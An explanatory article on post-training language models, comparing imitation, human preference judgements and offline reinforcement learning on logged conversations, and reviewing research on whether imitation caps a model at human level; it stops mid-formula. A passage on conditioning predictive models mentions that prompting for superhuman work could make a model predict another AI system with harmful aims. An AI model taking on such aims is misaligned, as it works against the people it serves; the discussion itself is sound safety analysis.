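# Learning from human preferences and learning from logged conversations: what each can teach a language model

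## Three kinds of human data a language model can learn from

A language model is a program that computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, given the text so far. Tokens are words or fragments of words. To write a reply, the model draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a special token that marks the end.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. This stage, pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge and fluency, but the resulting model only continues whatever text it receives. The researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 1* of his course on the subject, shows a pretrained Llama 3.1 model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to name the governor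 of Florida and a senator from Arizona. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers add a second stage, post-training, for which they hire people to write replies, ask people to compare replies, or collect conversations people have already had.

### Policies, imitation and reward

Much of the vocabulary of post-training comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with trial and error. A system finds itself in a *state*, takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the action was. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses. Lambert uses a thermostat as the simple case. The state is the room temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, the reward is positive while the room stays near the target, and one possible policy is to heat whenever the temperature is below 70°F. In a conversation, the state is everything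 the two parties have written so far and the action is the next reply. (Some papers count each token as an action, which changes the bookkeeping more than the idea.)

A policy for conversation therefore assigns a probability, written π(*y* | *x*), to each possible reply *y* given the conversation so far *x*. A language model already does this, since the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Post-training methods differ in how they change these probabilities.

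*Imitation* raises the probability of replies that people wrote. Each training example pairs a conversation *x* with a reply *y*\* from a person, the *source*. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce this loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^*)}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t}\right)$$

Here $y^*_t$ is the token at position *t* in the human reply, and $y^*_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the exact tokens in that reply. No term in the formula depends on whether the reply was correct or helped anyone. Other names for imitation are supervised fine-tuning and behavioural cloning.

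Reinforcement learning aims at reward instead. In a tutorial on the field, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard objective, which is to find the policy π that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step *t*, $a_t$ is the action, *r* is the reward and *H* is the last step. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The symbol τ stands for a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions, and the expectation is over the trajectories that the policy itself would produce. This matters in conversation because a different reply draws a different answer from the other person, so a choice in the first turn may help or cause trouble five turns later.

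### One support conversation as training data

Suppose a customer writes to an internet provider that the connection drops every evening. The support worker asks whether this happens on every device or only one, and the customer answers that it happens only on the laptop. The worker explains how to make the laptop forget the network and rejoin it. The customer tries this, reports that it works, and does not write again that week. The company's system marks the case as solved.

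A developer can use this exchange as a *demonstration*. In the first training example, *x* is the customer's opening message and *y*\* is the worker's question. In the second, *x* is the conversation up to "only on the laptop" and *y*\* is the worker's instructions. The worker chose both replies. Nobody judged them beyond deciding that the transcript was fit to copy, and the training doesn't use the fact that the connection now works.

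Demonstrations don't have to come from real service work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for training, and this part of the data covered about 13,000 prompts. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had trainers write both the user's and the assistant's sides of a conversation, with suggestions from a model. A trainer who plays a customer with a faulty connection has no real connection to repair, so the conversation has no outcome to record.

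To get a *preference judgement*, the developer keeps only the customer's opening message and has the model write two replies, one that lists eight possible remedies and one that asks which devices lose the connection. A contractor marks one as better, judging from the text alone before any customer has acted on either reply. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine replies to a prompt. They acknowledge that the contractors had not written the prompts and so could misjudge what the user wanted. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

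In the example, raters might well prefer the list of remedies. OpenAI reported that its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and blamed ChatGPT's wordiness in part on this bias. The short question led to the repair in the real exchange, but it can look like a failure to answer.

Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, on many such judgements so that it can score any reply. In its narrow sense, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) means training the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, while a penalty keeps it close to the *reference model* it started from. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people also use the term loosely for a family of overlapping methods.

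The same exchange can also serve as a *logged conversation with an outcome*. The developer keeps the whole conversation and attaches a number, such as 1 for a solved case and 0 for an unsolved one. The worker chose the replies, but the number depends on what the customer did afterwards and on the company's rule for what counts as solved. The developer can assign it only after the conversation ends. *Offline reinforcement learning* takes a fixed collection of such records and looks for a policy that would earn more reward.

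The single number covers the whole conversation, so the training method has to estimate how much the question and the instructions each contributed. *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) formats the data for this in the usual way. It splits each conversation into steps, gives every step but the last a reward of zero, and uses the outcome as the reward for the last step.

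An outcome is more objective evidence than a reader's impression, but it can also mislead. Customers stop writing when they give up in disgust as well as when they are satisfied, so a rule that counts silence as success would reward a worker who drove a customer away.

| | Demonstration | Preference judgement | Logged conversation with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reply | The support worker, or a hired writer | The model, which wrote all the candidates | The support worker, or a model already in service |
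| Who judged it | Nobody, beyond the selection of transcripts | A contractor | The customer, through later behaviour, and whoever defined success |
| When | No separate judgement | After reading the candidates, before anyone acts on them | At the end of the conversation or later |
| On what evidence | None about results | The text of the prompt and the replies | What happened next |
| What training does with it | Makes the reply more probable | Fits a reward model, then raises its score | Estimates which replies lead to reward and favours them |

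### Who took part in the conversation, and when the model learns

The support exchange belongs to a *human-human log*, a record of people talking with people. A log of support staff shows the habits of people who do the job, including questions that a given model would seldom ask. A *human-model log* records people talking with a language model, so it contains the model's own replies, including its mistakes, and users' reactions to them.

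*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) names two large collections of human-model conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and describes the feedback in them as often implicit and noisy. Users rarely say whether a reply was good, and instead rephrase the request, complain, say thanks or leave. Researchers have still turned such logs into training signals. The WildFeedback dataset contains pairs of better and worse replies derived from them, and WildFB contains graded labels of user satisfaction. A developer can thus turn the same recorded conversation into a demonstration, a preference pair or an exchange with an outcome.

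Methods also differ in when learning takes place. In online reinforcement learning, as Levine and colleagues describe it, the policy acts, the results are used to update it, and the updated policy collects more data. In the offline setting, the data is collected once, perhaps under a policy that nobody recorded, and the new policy doesn't interact with customers until training has finished. Online learning from conversations needs a live person for each trial, and some of those people will receive the policy's worst attempts. Offline learning can use conversations a company already has, but they don't show how a customer would have answered a different reply.

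RLHF falls between online and offline learning. During its reinforcement learning stage, the model keeps writing new replies and the reward model scores them immediately, which resembles online learning, but no person reads the replies and no conversation continues. Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a "bandit environment", a term from a classic problem about choosing among slot machines. The model receives a prompt and gives one reply, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. A later alternative, direct preference optimization, works without a separate reward model and, as Lambert explains, trains the language model directly on a fixed set of preference pairs. A method can therefore be offline and still learn from preferences, because "offline" describes how the data reach the learner, not what people contributed to them.

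### Satisfying preferences and pursuing a goal

Sergey Levine, a reinforcement learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and first author of the 2020 tutorial, drew a sharper contrast in a post on his newsletter, *Learning and Control*. The archive dates the post to 4 December 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared, so its comments on ChatGPT apply to the first version.

In *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, Levine wrote that this version gave compelling answers but almost never asked the user a clarifying question. OpenAI listed the same fault in its announcement, saying that the model would ideally ask when a query was ambiguous but usually guessed. Levine traced the fault to how developers had framed the problem. A reply can be treated as an output that should satisfy the user's preferences, or as an action in a sequence that serves a goal. In the support case,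 a good opening reply under the preference view is one that a reader would rate highly. Under the goal view, the aim is a working connection, so the model should ask the question about devices if asking makes a repair more likely, regardless of how a reader would rate it.

A year later, Hong and colleagues, including Levine, made the point more precisely. They wrote that standard RLHF is "single-step", meaning that it maximises the score of one response. This causes no harm when the prompt contains everything the model needs, but often the user knows something the model doesn't, such as a traveller's budget or a pupil's grasp of the basics. If the best answer depends on that missing fact, an objective that scores only one reply favours making the best available guess. An objective that covers the whole conversation can reward asking the user a question, because the answer improves every later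 reply.

Levine concluded from this distinction that satisfying preferences, though important, does not by itself produce autonomous agents that outperform people at specific tasks, especially interactive ones. An agent that directly maximises an end goal, and can draw on enormous amounts of data about human behaviour, could likely achieve some goals much more effectively than people do. He reasoned that some rewards depend on later behaviour that neither the designer nor the user could easily express as a preference. Recommendation systems already learn this way, from what people click on. A tutoring program might take its reward from an exam that the student sits after the lesson, whereas a rater who reads the lesson can only guess at the result. Levine argued this from principle. The post reports experiments with a picture-guessing dialogue and Reddit-style comments, tasks he called not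 especially challenging, and it does not compare any agent with people.

The argument also combines two differences that can vary independently, which are whether the reward applies to a single reply or a whole conversation, and whether it comes from a person's stated judgement or an observed result. Developers can ask people to judge entire conversations, and *CollabLLM* (2025) cites several studies that extend RLHF to many turns by rewarding the conversation as a whole. Raters can also favour clarifying questions when they look at one reply at a time. Hong and colleagues point to earlier work that trained an information-seeking assistant this way, but object that it relied on raters being able to tell which questions would prove useful. Part of Levine's claim therefore still holds when people judge whole conversations, because they can reward only what they recognise as good, whereas a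 reward based on outcomes can favour a move whose merit nobody noticed.

### A language model as a model of people

Levine's case for logged conversations starts from the view that a language model is, most literally, a model of the buttons people press on a keyboard. A model trained only on human text assigns a higher probability to the right answer to a mathematics problem only because people typed wrong answers less often. This makes its answers unreliable, but a program that deals with people needs to predict what they will do, and a model of human typing is valuable for that. A planner could use the language model to predict how a customer would respond to each candidate reply. Alternatively, a learning algorithm could estimate future reward from the model's internal representations, which plausibly track things like the customer's mood.

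Hong and colleagues also used this idea when they had a language model generate both sides of many conversations and then applied offline reinforcement learning to them. They reasoned that a model can simulate what a person could do but not what an optimal agent should do. Levine still held this view in 2025. In his post *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, as quoted by the Hacker News commenter latentnumber (2025), he suggested that language models may gain their abilities by building "a crude copy of human cognitive processes".

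Goal-directed training still needs data, and Levine thought that collecting it through live interaction would take impractical amounts for each new application. But people already do most of these tasks, and there are records of them teaching, selling and troubleshooting. Imitation would train a model to copy the replies in those records, while offline reinforcement learning would estimate which replies led to good results and favour those, so the model might, in principle, perform better than the best person in the records.

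Post-training has changed a great deal since the first ChatGPT. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes a move in 2025 to rewards that a program can verify, such as a correct mathematical answer or code that passes its tests, and a move in 2026 to training over many turns and for agents. In Lambert's account, human preferences are still used but are no longer central. By June 2026, according to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one.

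Levine's claim therefore needs testing in parts. Does copying human replies limit a model to the level of the people it copies? How much can a preference judgement convey, and does the model stop improving at the limit of the judge's ability? Can offline reinforcement learning assemble a policy better than that of anyone in the log? Which facts about a conversation are missing from a log of other people's talk? Users' reactions to a model's own replies may supply some of those facts, if the reactions aren't too noisy. And if models now outperform people in conversation, which kind of training is responsible?

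## Whether copying human replies caps performance

Imitation rewards a model for resembling its data and for nothing else. Levine compared such a model to an architect too busy making a building's columns look authentically Greek to check that it will stand. It seems to follow that a model trained on people's replies can do no better than those people. The argument has four steps:

1. Imitation drives the model towards the distribution of replies in its data.
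2. Each of those replies is only as good as its author could make it.
3. When a model draws its replies from a mixture of authors, its expected score is the average of theirs.
4. An average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it, so the model can't beat its best source.

### The proof

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version of this argument and then looked for ways round it. Suppose there are *k* sources, and source *i* gives reply *y* to input *x* with probability $\pi_i(y \mid x)$. The score of any policy π is its average reward *r*(*x*, *y*) over a set of test inputs:

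$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{test}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

For each training input, one source picked at random writes the reply. The data therefore follow the mixture

$$\bar{\pi}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\pi_i(y \mid x)$$

Given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any policy, the imitation loss is lowest when the trained model $\hat{\pi}$ equals this mixture exactly. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so

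$$R(\hat{\pi}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(\pi_i) \le \max_i R(\pi_i)$$

Zhang and colleagues define *transcendence* as $R(\hat{\pi})$ being greater than the score of the best source. Their Proposition 1 rules this out under the conditions above. For example, if three sources score 50%, 60% and 70%, an exact imitator scores 60%, which is below the best source.

The same reasoning applies to whole conversations. If a single source writes all the replies in each conversation and the model is given everything written so far, then multiplying the probabilities of the model's successive replies gives a mixture of the sources' distributions over whole conversations. So the model's average result is again the average of the sources' results.

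The proof assumes that the model has unlimited data and fits it exactly, that every source is equally likely to answer every input, and that the model samples at temperature 1, which means that it uses the probabilities it learned. The sources' shares can be unequal as long as they are the same for every input. If one source wrote half of all the replies on every topic, the model's score would be a weighted average of the sources' scores, which still can't exceed the highest of those scores.

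An imitator usually does worse when its data is limited, and it can do worse than the average person it copies. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, used a simple linear model to show that if people write down only part of what they have observed, a learner that copies them does worse than they do on everything they left out. In a long interaction, one odd move may also put the imitator in a situation its sources never faced, where it has little to copy and its errors compound.

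An inexact fit can occasionally help. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* points out that the patterns easy for a neural network to learn differ from those easy for people, so the network may not learn mistakes that come from specifically human habits of thought. But anyone deliberately trying to outperform the best source has more to gain from the other two assumptions.

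### Lower temperature as a vote

A developer can change how a trained model samples without changing what it has learned. At temperature τ, the model draws each reply with probability

$$\pi_\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y' \mid x)^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose the model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At temperature 1, it samples them at those rates. At temperature 0.5, it gives the most probable answer 66% of the time, and at 0.1, more than 99% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the model gives only that answer.

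If many people answered the same question in the training data, the most probable answer is the one they gave most often. Sampling at a very low temperature thus amounts to a vote among these sources. Zhang and colleagues proved that an imitator beats its best source at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if it would beat that source by always giving its most probable answer.

A model can outperform its source even when it imitates only one person. If a person knows every answer but slips on one question in five and picks an answer at random, the right answer is still the most probable one on every question, so a zero-temperature imitator gets them all right. Abreu, Zhang and Cunningham all treat removing such slips as a way to outperform the sources. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this *denoising*.

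Voting removes only the errors that people don't share. Suppose a set contains two types of questions. On 75% of the questions, each person is right with probability 0.7, and the wrong answers are spread over many possibilities. On the other 25%, each person is right with probability 0.3, and everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer.

| | Errors scatter (75% of questions) | One shared wrong answer (25%) | Overall |
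|---|---|---|---|
| Each source | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Imitator at temperature 1 | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Imitator at temperature 0 | 100% | 0% | 75% |

The zero-temperature imitator beats every person it learned from by 15 points. But it gets every question with a shared error wrong, while those people got 30% of them right. If such questions made up half the set, the imitator and the people would both score 50%. If they made up more than half, lowering the temperature would leave the model worse than the people it copied. In customer support, a shared error might be most workers blaming the router for a fault in the laptop. The imitator would then give the router as the cause every time, even though a few workers would find the real one.

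On the other hand, the sources don't have to be right very often. The right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one, so if people are right 20% of the time, the right answer can still be the most common, as long as their mistakes are spread across enough different answers.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the prediction on chess, where skill is easy to measure. They trained small language models on about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023, to predict the written record of each game character by character. The records included the moves and the final result, but not the board, the rules, or any information about how strong the players were.

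Each model learned only from players with ratings up to 1000, 1300 or 1500, where a higher number means a stronger player. To rate the models, the researchers had each play 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a conventional chess program. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. They exceeded the highest rating in their data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players.

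Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Using Stockfish's estimates, the researchers calculated that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the weakest model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits how weaker players tend to lose, by playing reasonably for most of the game and then blundering at a key moment. Different players blunder in different ways, so the sound move gets the most votes.

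Zhang and colleagues tried to explain the 1500 model's failure by measuring how much players disagreed about what to do in the same position. Disagreement was greatest in the data capped at 1000 and smallest in the data capped at 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes, because stronger players tend to make the same mistakes as each other. This remains a hypothesis, because the researchers could measure disagreement only in positions that came up more than 100 times, and most middlegame positions occur once.

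Chess also suits voting better than conversation does. Players who choose the same move write the same few characters, so their votes add up, but support workers who give the same advice will word it differently. Because a language model applies temperature to one token at a time, lowering it favors the most common opening words, which don't necessarily lead to the most common advice. Zhang and colleagues did find that several pretrained language models scored better on SQuAD 2.0, a test of answering questions about Wikipedia passages, as the temperature fell. The answers are short, however, and because the test doesn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training text, the result supports denoising in language but not transcendence.

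### Facts about an invented world

To control exactly what each source knew, Abreu and colleagues built a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by facts, with about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts. They took the structure from Wikidata, an online database of facts, but had a language model replace all the names with fictional ones so that pretraining could not supply the answers. Simulated sources then wrote short paragraphs about the entities, including the sources' own false beliefs. The researchers trained a language model on these paragraphs and tested whether it could complete sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is".

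In the denoising experiment, each source was correct on the same proportion of facts, with errors drawn at random. With 100 sources that were each correct on only 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single source, as Proposition 1 implies.

This worked because the errors were random, which is hard to count on outside a simulation. Suppose ten specialists answer multiple-choice questions with four options. Each is always right in a different one of ten fields and guesses in the other nine, so each scores 32.5% overall. Their pooled answers to any question contain the right option 32.5% of the time and each wrong option 22.5% of the time, so an imitator at zero temperature, which always picks the most common answer, gets every question right. Zhang and colleagues proved this for any number of such specialists.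 But people seldom guess at random outside their own field. Abreu and colleagues point out that they often share the same misconceptions, and then the nine outsiders outvote the one specialist who knows the answer.

### Sources who write about what they know

Non-experts do no harm if they don't answer questions outside their field. A lawyer is more likely than a doctor to answer a question about contracts, so a model that predicts the likely answer will mostly predict a lawyer's. Abreu and colleagues call this *selection*. It violates the assumption that every source is equally likely to answer every input, and it can work even at temperature 1.

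Let *g*(*i* | *x*) be the probability that a reply to input *x* came from source *i*. The exact imitator is now

$$\hat{\pi}(y \mid x) = \sum_{i} g(i \mid x)\,\pi_i(y \mid x)$$

Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 30% of medical ones, and a doctor does the reverse. Both score 60% on a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions. A model that imitates their replies also scores 60% if each person writes half the replies in both subjects. If each writes 90% of the replies in their own field, the model scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84%.

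For two sources *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues derived a condition that must hold before an imitator can beat both. Write $r_x(\pi_a)$ for the average reward of source *a* on input *x*. Compared with *a*, the imitator changes its score only where it gives *b*'s reply instead, so to beat *a* it needs

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[g(b \mid x)\left(r_x(\pi_b) - r_x(\pi_a)\right)\right] > 0$$

To beat *b* it needs the same inequality with the letters exchanged. Adding the two gives

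$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\left(r_x(\pi_a) - r_x(\pi_b)\right)\left(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x)\right)\right] > 0$$

In words, each source must tend to write more of the replies on questions where it is the better of the two. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose *a* is right about everything, *b* is right about half the questions, and *a* writes 80% of the replies on the half that *b* gets wrong. The condition holds, yet the imitator scores 90% and *a* scores 100%, because *b*'s replies are never better than *a*'s.

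Abreu and colleagues tested selection by dividing the facts in their invented world into 5,000 areas and giving each source expertise in some of them. Each source was correct on 10% of all facts in one version and on only 1% in another. With enough sources, the model got nearly everything right in both versions. Its accuracy fell when the researchers had the sources write more outside their expertise.

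How well this carries over to real text depends on who chooses to write. Cunningham observes that language models answer questions about fish like a fish biologist and questions about astrology like an astrologer. For most subjects, the people who write the most know more than average. For conspiracy theories and some partisan disputes, they may know less, and an imitator would then do worse than the average person. Cunningham also conjectures that if two people each wrote answers to every possible question, the model would learn the average of their beliefs. It would then do worse than each person on the questions that person had studied.

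Post-training on written demonstrations can weaken selection for the same reason. When a few dozen contractors write the example replies on every subject, as they did for InstructGPT, they write mostly outside their own fields. Cunningham notes that this kind of training improves most test scores but could make a model worse at drawing on knowledge that only specialists have.

Logs of real service work vary in the same way. When a company sends billing questions to its billing staff, this routing builds selection into its log. If a company instead gives each customer to the next free worker, the workers' shares of the log are close to equal, as in Proposition 1, and a model that copies the log at temperature 1 will perform like the average worker.

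### Answers that no source had

In denoising and selection, at least one person in the data already has the right answer. Abreu and colleagues describe a third mode, *generalisation*, in which the model answers questions that no single person in the data could answer.

In Cunningham's algebraic example, the answer to every question is a sum of three unknown quantities, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, each with a plus or a minus sign. One person has observed $w_1 + w_2 + w_3$ and $w_1 - w_2 + w_3$. Another has observed $w_1 + w_2 + w_3$ and $w_1 + w_2 - w_3$. Neither can work out $w_1 - w_2 - w_3$, but a learner with both records can, by adding the two observations that differ and subtracting the one they share. If the shared observation is 8 and the others are 4 and 6, the answer is 4 + 6 − 8 = 2. Although the learner has only copied what people wrote, fitting one set of quantities to everybody's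 answers lets it answer questions that no one had asked.

The example works because the learner already assumes, correctly, that answers are sums. A language model has to find such structure itself. Abreu and colleagues tested whether one would, using questions that join two facts, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step examples in which one source had both facts. They then tested it on questions where one source had the screenwriter's name and another had the award.

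The model completed the single facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of the new two-step questions correctly. A shortcut that ignores the first fact and gives the most common answer to the second part, such as the award that appears most often in the data, scored 20%. When the researchers varied the wording of the single facts in training, the model's score rose to 37%. The score passed 60% when they let the model write the intermediate name before answering.

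Abreu and colleagues explain the first result by a preference for simple solutions. A model could memorise every two-step answer separately, or it could store the single facts and learn one rule for joining them. Using the rule is simpler once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by more than a fixed amount, which reflects the complexity of the rule itself. This experiment had 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, and accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added examples. But the model still failed on about two-thirds of the questions, so either the preference for simplicity was weaker than the theory assumes or the fixed amount was large.

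Writing out the intermediate step helps because, once the screenwriter's name is on the page, the rest of the question depends on a single fact that one source had, and selection is enough to answer it. A model that reasons in writing can therefore combine facts that it would fail to combine if it had to answer at once.

### Predicting text and writing it

Critics also dispute the second step of the cap argument, that replies are only as good as their writers could make them. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that this step confuses two tasks, and that predicting what someone will write can take far more skill than writing it.

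One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The author picks two primes and multiplies them, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. Similarly, scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, but the model must predict the results from the description of the method. Authors may also spend hours revising a passage that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token.

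Later versions of the argument use medical examples. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes a hospital report on a confused and trembling patient that breaks off just before the level of ammonia in the blood. A model has to judge what was happening in the patient's body to predict the next word, whereas the doctor only had to read the laboratory result. In mid-2026, *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, in the newsletter AGI Friday, used a similar case against what it described as a common argument. In that case, doctors record the histories of patients with a new disease that no doctor among them understands. A model would need something like a theory of the disease to predict those histories well.

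One commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, agreed with *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that learning to predict text does not stop at human level, but rejected the further claim that the training task is harder than being a human. Another commenter added that the lowest possible loss on a task reveals little about the loss a particular system will reach. Yudkowsky had conceded this in his example of the primes, writing that GPT obviously would not manage large ones. The examples show that training keeps rewarding improvement beyond the level of the people who wrote the text, but not that a given model achieves it.

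A model can also predict replies well and still write bad ones. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows you well enough to predict your mistakes. She is less error-prone than you are, but she makes your mistakes when she plays you. Similarly, when a support worker would probably have given bad advice, a model that predicts better will continue the conversation with bad advice more reliably. Proposition 1 already allows for this, since the exact imitator in the proof predicts the sources' replies as well as possible but still scores only their average.

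A model can show this extra skill when the text it is completing records something other than a person's opinion. Cunningham gives a hypothetical example in which a model has learned from old astronomical records a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, the model would answer as an astronomer would, with the accepted theory. But if given a report that observers saw Venus on 16 June, with the position left blank, it would fill in its own better prediction. In 2023, Cunningham knew of no clear example of a language model that outperformed people in this way.

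In logged conversations, the worker's messages show what workers tend to advise, and the customer's next message often shows whether the advice worked. To predict the customer's message well, a model needs some estimate of which advice succeeds, and this estimate could be better than the worker's. But a model that only copies the worker's side doesn't use the estimate to choose its replies. Levine proposes planning with a language model to make use of that knowledge.

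### Asking for an abler author

A user can also change whose text the model predicts. Levine mentions an early trick for code-writing models, which was to begin the prompt with "I am an expert Python coder". In the selection formula, these words change the input *x*, which shifts the weights *g*(*i* | *x*) towards authors who write good code.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) developed this into a general method in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They treat a language model as a predictor of what would appear in its training data, and a prompt as evidence about the situation in which someone wrote the text. They tried the method with a version of GPT-3.5 at temperature 0. Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution existed. When they added text presenting it as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation,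 the model began to describe a solution.

The second output was not a solution, which shows the weakness of the method. A prompt can supply evidence that a document contains claims of excellence, and the model then predicts a document containing such claims. Whether that text is competent or only confident depends on how closely competence and confidence are correlated in the data. The model had also been through RLHF, so its response doesn't cleanly show what a model trained only to imitate would do.

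Hubinger and colleagues hoped to get better research from models by asking for work from the future, which would presumably surpass today's. They guessed that models of the time wrote what a present-day author might write under a later date, rather than really predicting the future. They proposed attaching the true date and web address to every training document, so that a user could more credibly ask for text from a particular time and website.

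The main limit is that a good predictor won't predict a brilliant answer from people who could not have produced it. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if nobody alive could plausibly do a task at a superhuman level, asking a model to predict present-day text will not bring out that level of skill, even if the model has it. They distinguish what a median human would do from what any conceivable person or group of people could do, and they hoped that careful prompts would take a model from the first level to the second. Past the second level, the most plausible author is another AI system, so the model would be predicting that system's output. They considered this unsafe because the system might have harmful aims.

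A prompt can specify a result as well as an author. Zhang and colleagues mention Decision Transformer, a method that labels each recorded sequence of actions with the score it earned and trains a model to predict the sequence from the label. The model is then prompted with a higher score than any in the data. This is still imitation, but it requires a record of outcomes, which plain demonstrations don't include.

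### Four meanings of human level

People who say imitation stops at human level may mean any of four ceilings. The lowest is the average performance of the sources, $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R(\pi_i)$. An exact imitator trained on equal amounts of data from each source reaches this level at temperature 1, but a real one may fall short.

The next mark is the performance of the best source, $\max_i R(\pi_i)$, which is the ceiling in Proposition 1. The chess models exceeded it by voting, and the simulated specialists show that selection can exceed it too. Levine argued that offline reinforcement learning could pass it by combining parts of different conversations. Imitation can sometimes pass it as well, so passing it does not distinguish the two methods.

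The two methods differ more clearly in how they treat a good reply that is rare. Suppose one support worker in ten asks which devices lose the connection, while the other nine give the same list of remedies. At temperature 0, an imitator that can't tell the workers apart always gives the list, even if the question led to twice as many repairs. Imitation favours common replies, so it works well when those replies are also good.

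A higher ceiling is what the sources could do together, which in its simpler form means the best answer that any of them would give to each question. An exact imitator can't exceed this on questions the sources have covered, whatever the temperature, because it can return only replies that at least one of them might have written. Under Cunningham's strictest definition, superhuman performance means beating whoever is best at each question. Cunningham argues that removing noise and combining specialists won't achieve this, and that a model would need to interpolate between people's knowledge, start from better assumptions than theirs, or draw on knowledge that they can use but not put into words. The last requires people's judgements as well as their writing, and models trained on judgements have produced summaries that readers prefer to human-written ones.

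No single source could answer the two-step questions, so answering them goes beyond the simpler form of this ceiling. However, the sources could have answered them by combining their information. A person who had read both relevant paragraphs would easily have named the award.

The highest level of performance would be to write what no person or group could. Zhang and colleagues say that denoising is not evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert couldn't, and Abreu and colleagues leave the discovery of new skills out of their framework. By mid-2026, AI had solved the unit distance problem, an open question in geometry. According to the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson, as reported in AGI Friday, it did so by applying an idea from a different subfield. That resembles generalisation across sources on a much larger scale. But by then developers were also training models on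 rewards for correct answers, so the result can't show how far imitation alone would have gone.

For some tasks, the idea of exceeding this last ceiling has no meaning. Cunningham points out that a sentence means what people take it to mean, so a model can be more consistent than individual readers but can't be right where all of them are wrong. Much of what makes a reply polite or reassuring also depends on how people take it. But whether the customer's laptop stays connected doesn't depend on people's judgment, so a model could in principle find a remedy that no support worker has thought of.

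## What preference judgements teach a model

If only one support worker in ten gives the best reply, a model that imitates all ten will rarely give it. Preference judgements can help the model give it more often, because a person who compares two replies says which is better, regardless of how often people write each one.

### From comparisons to a score

In RLHF, developers first fine-tune a pretrained model to imitate good demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues describe in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The result becomes the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. People then compare its replies in pairs. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had people rank up to nine replies at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

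When developers ask people for marks out of ten instead of comparisons, the ratings are noisy and badly calibrated, as Yang explains in *Post-training*, a Stanford lecture. Two raters might give the same summary a 4 and a 7, yet both prefer it to the same alternative.

The reward model is usually a copy of the reference model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). To connect this number to people's choices, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The probability that a person prefers reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ is

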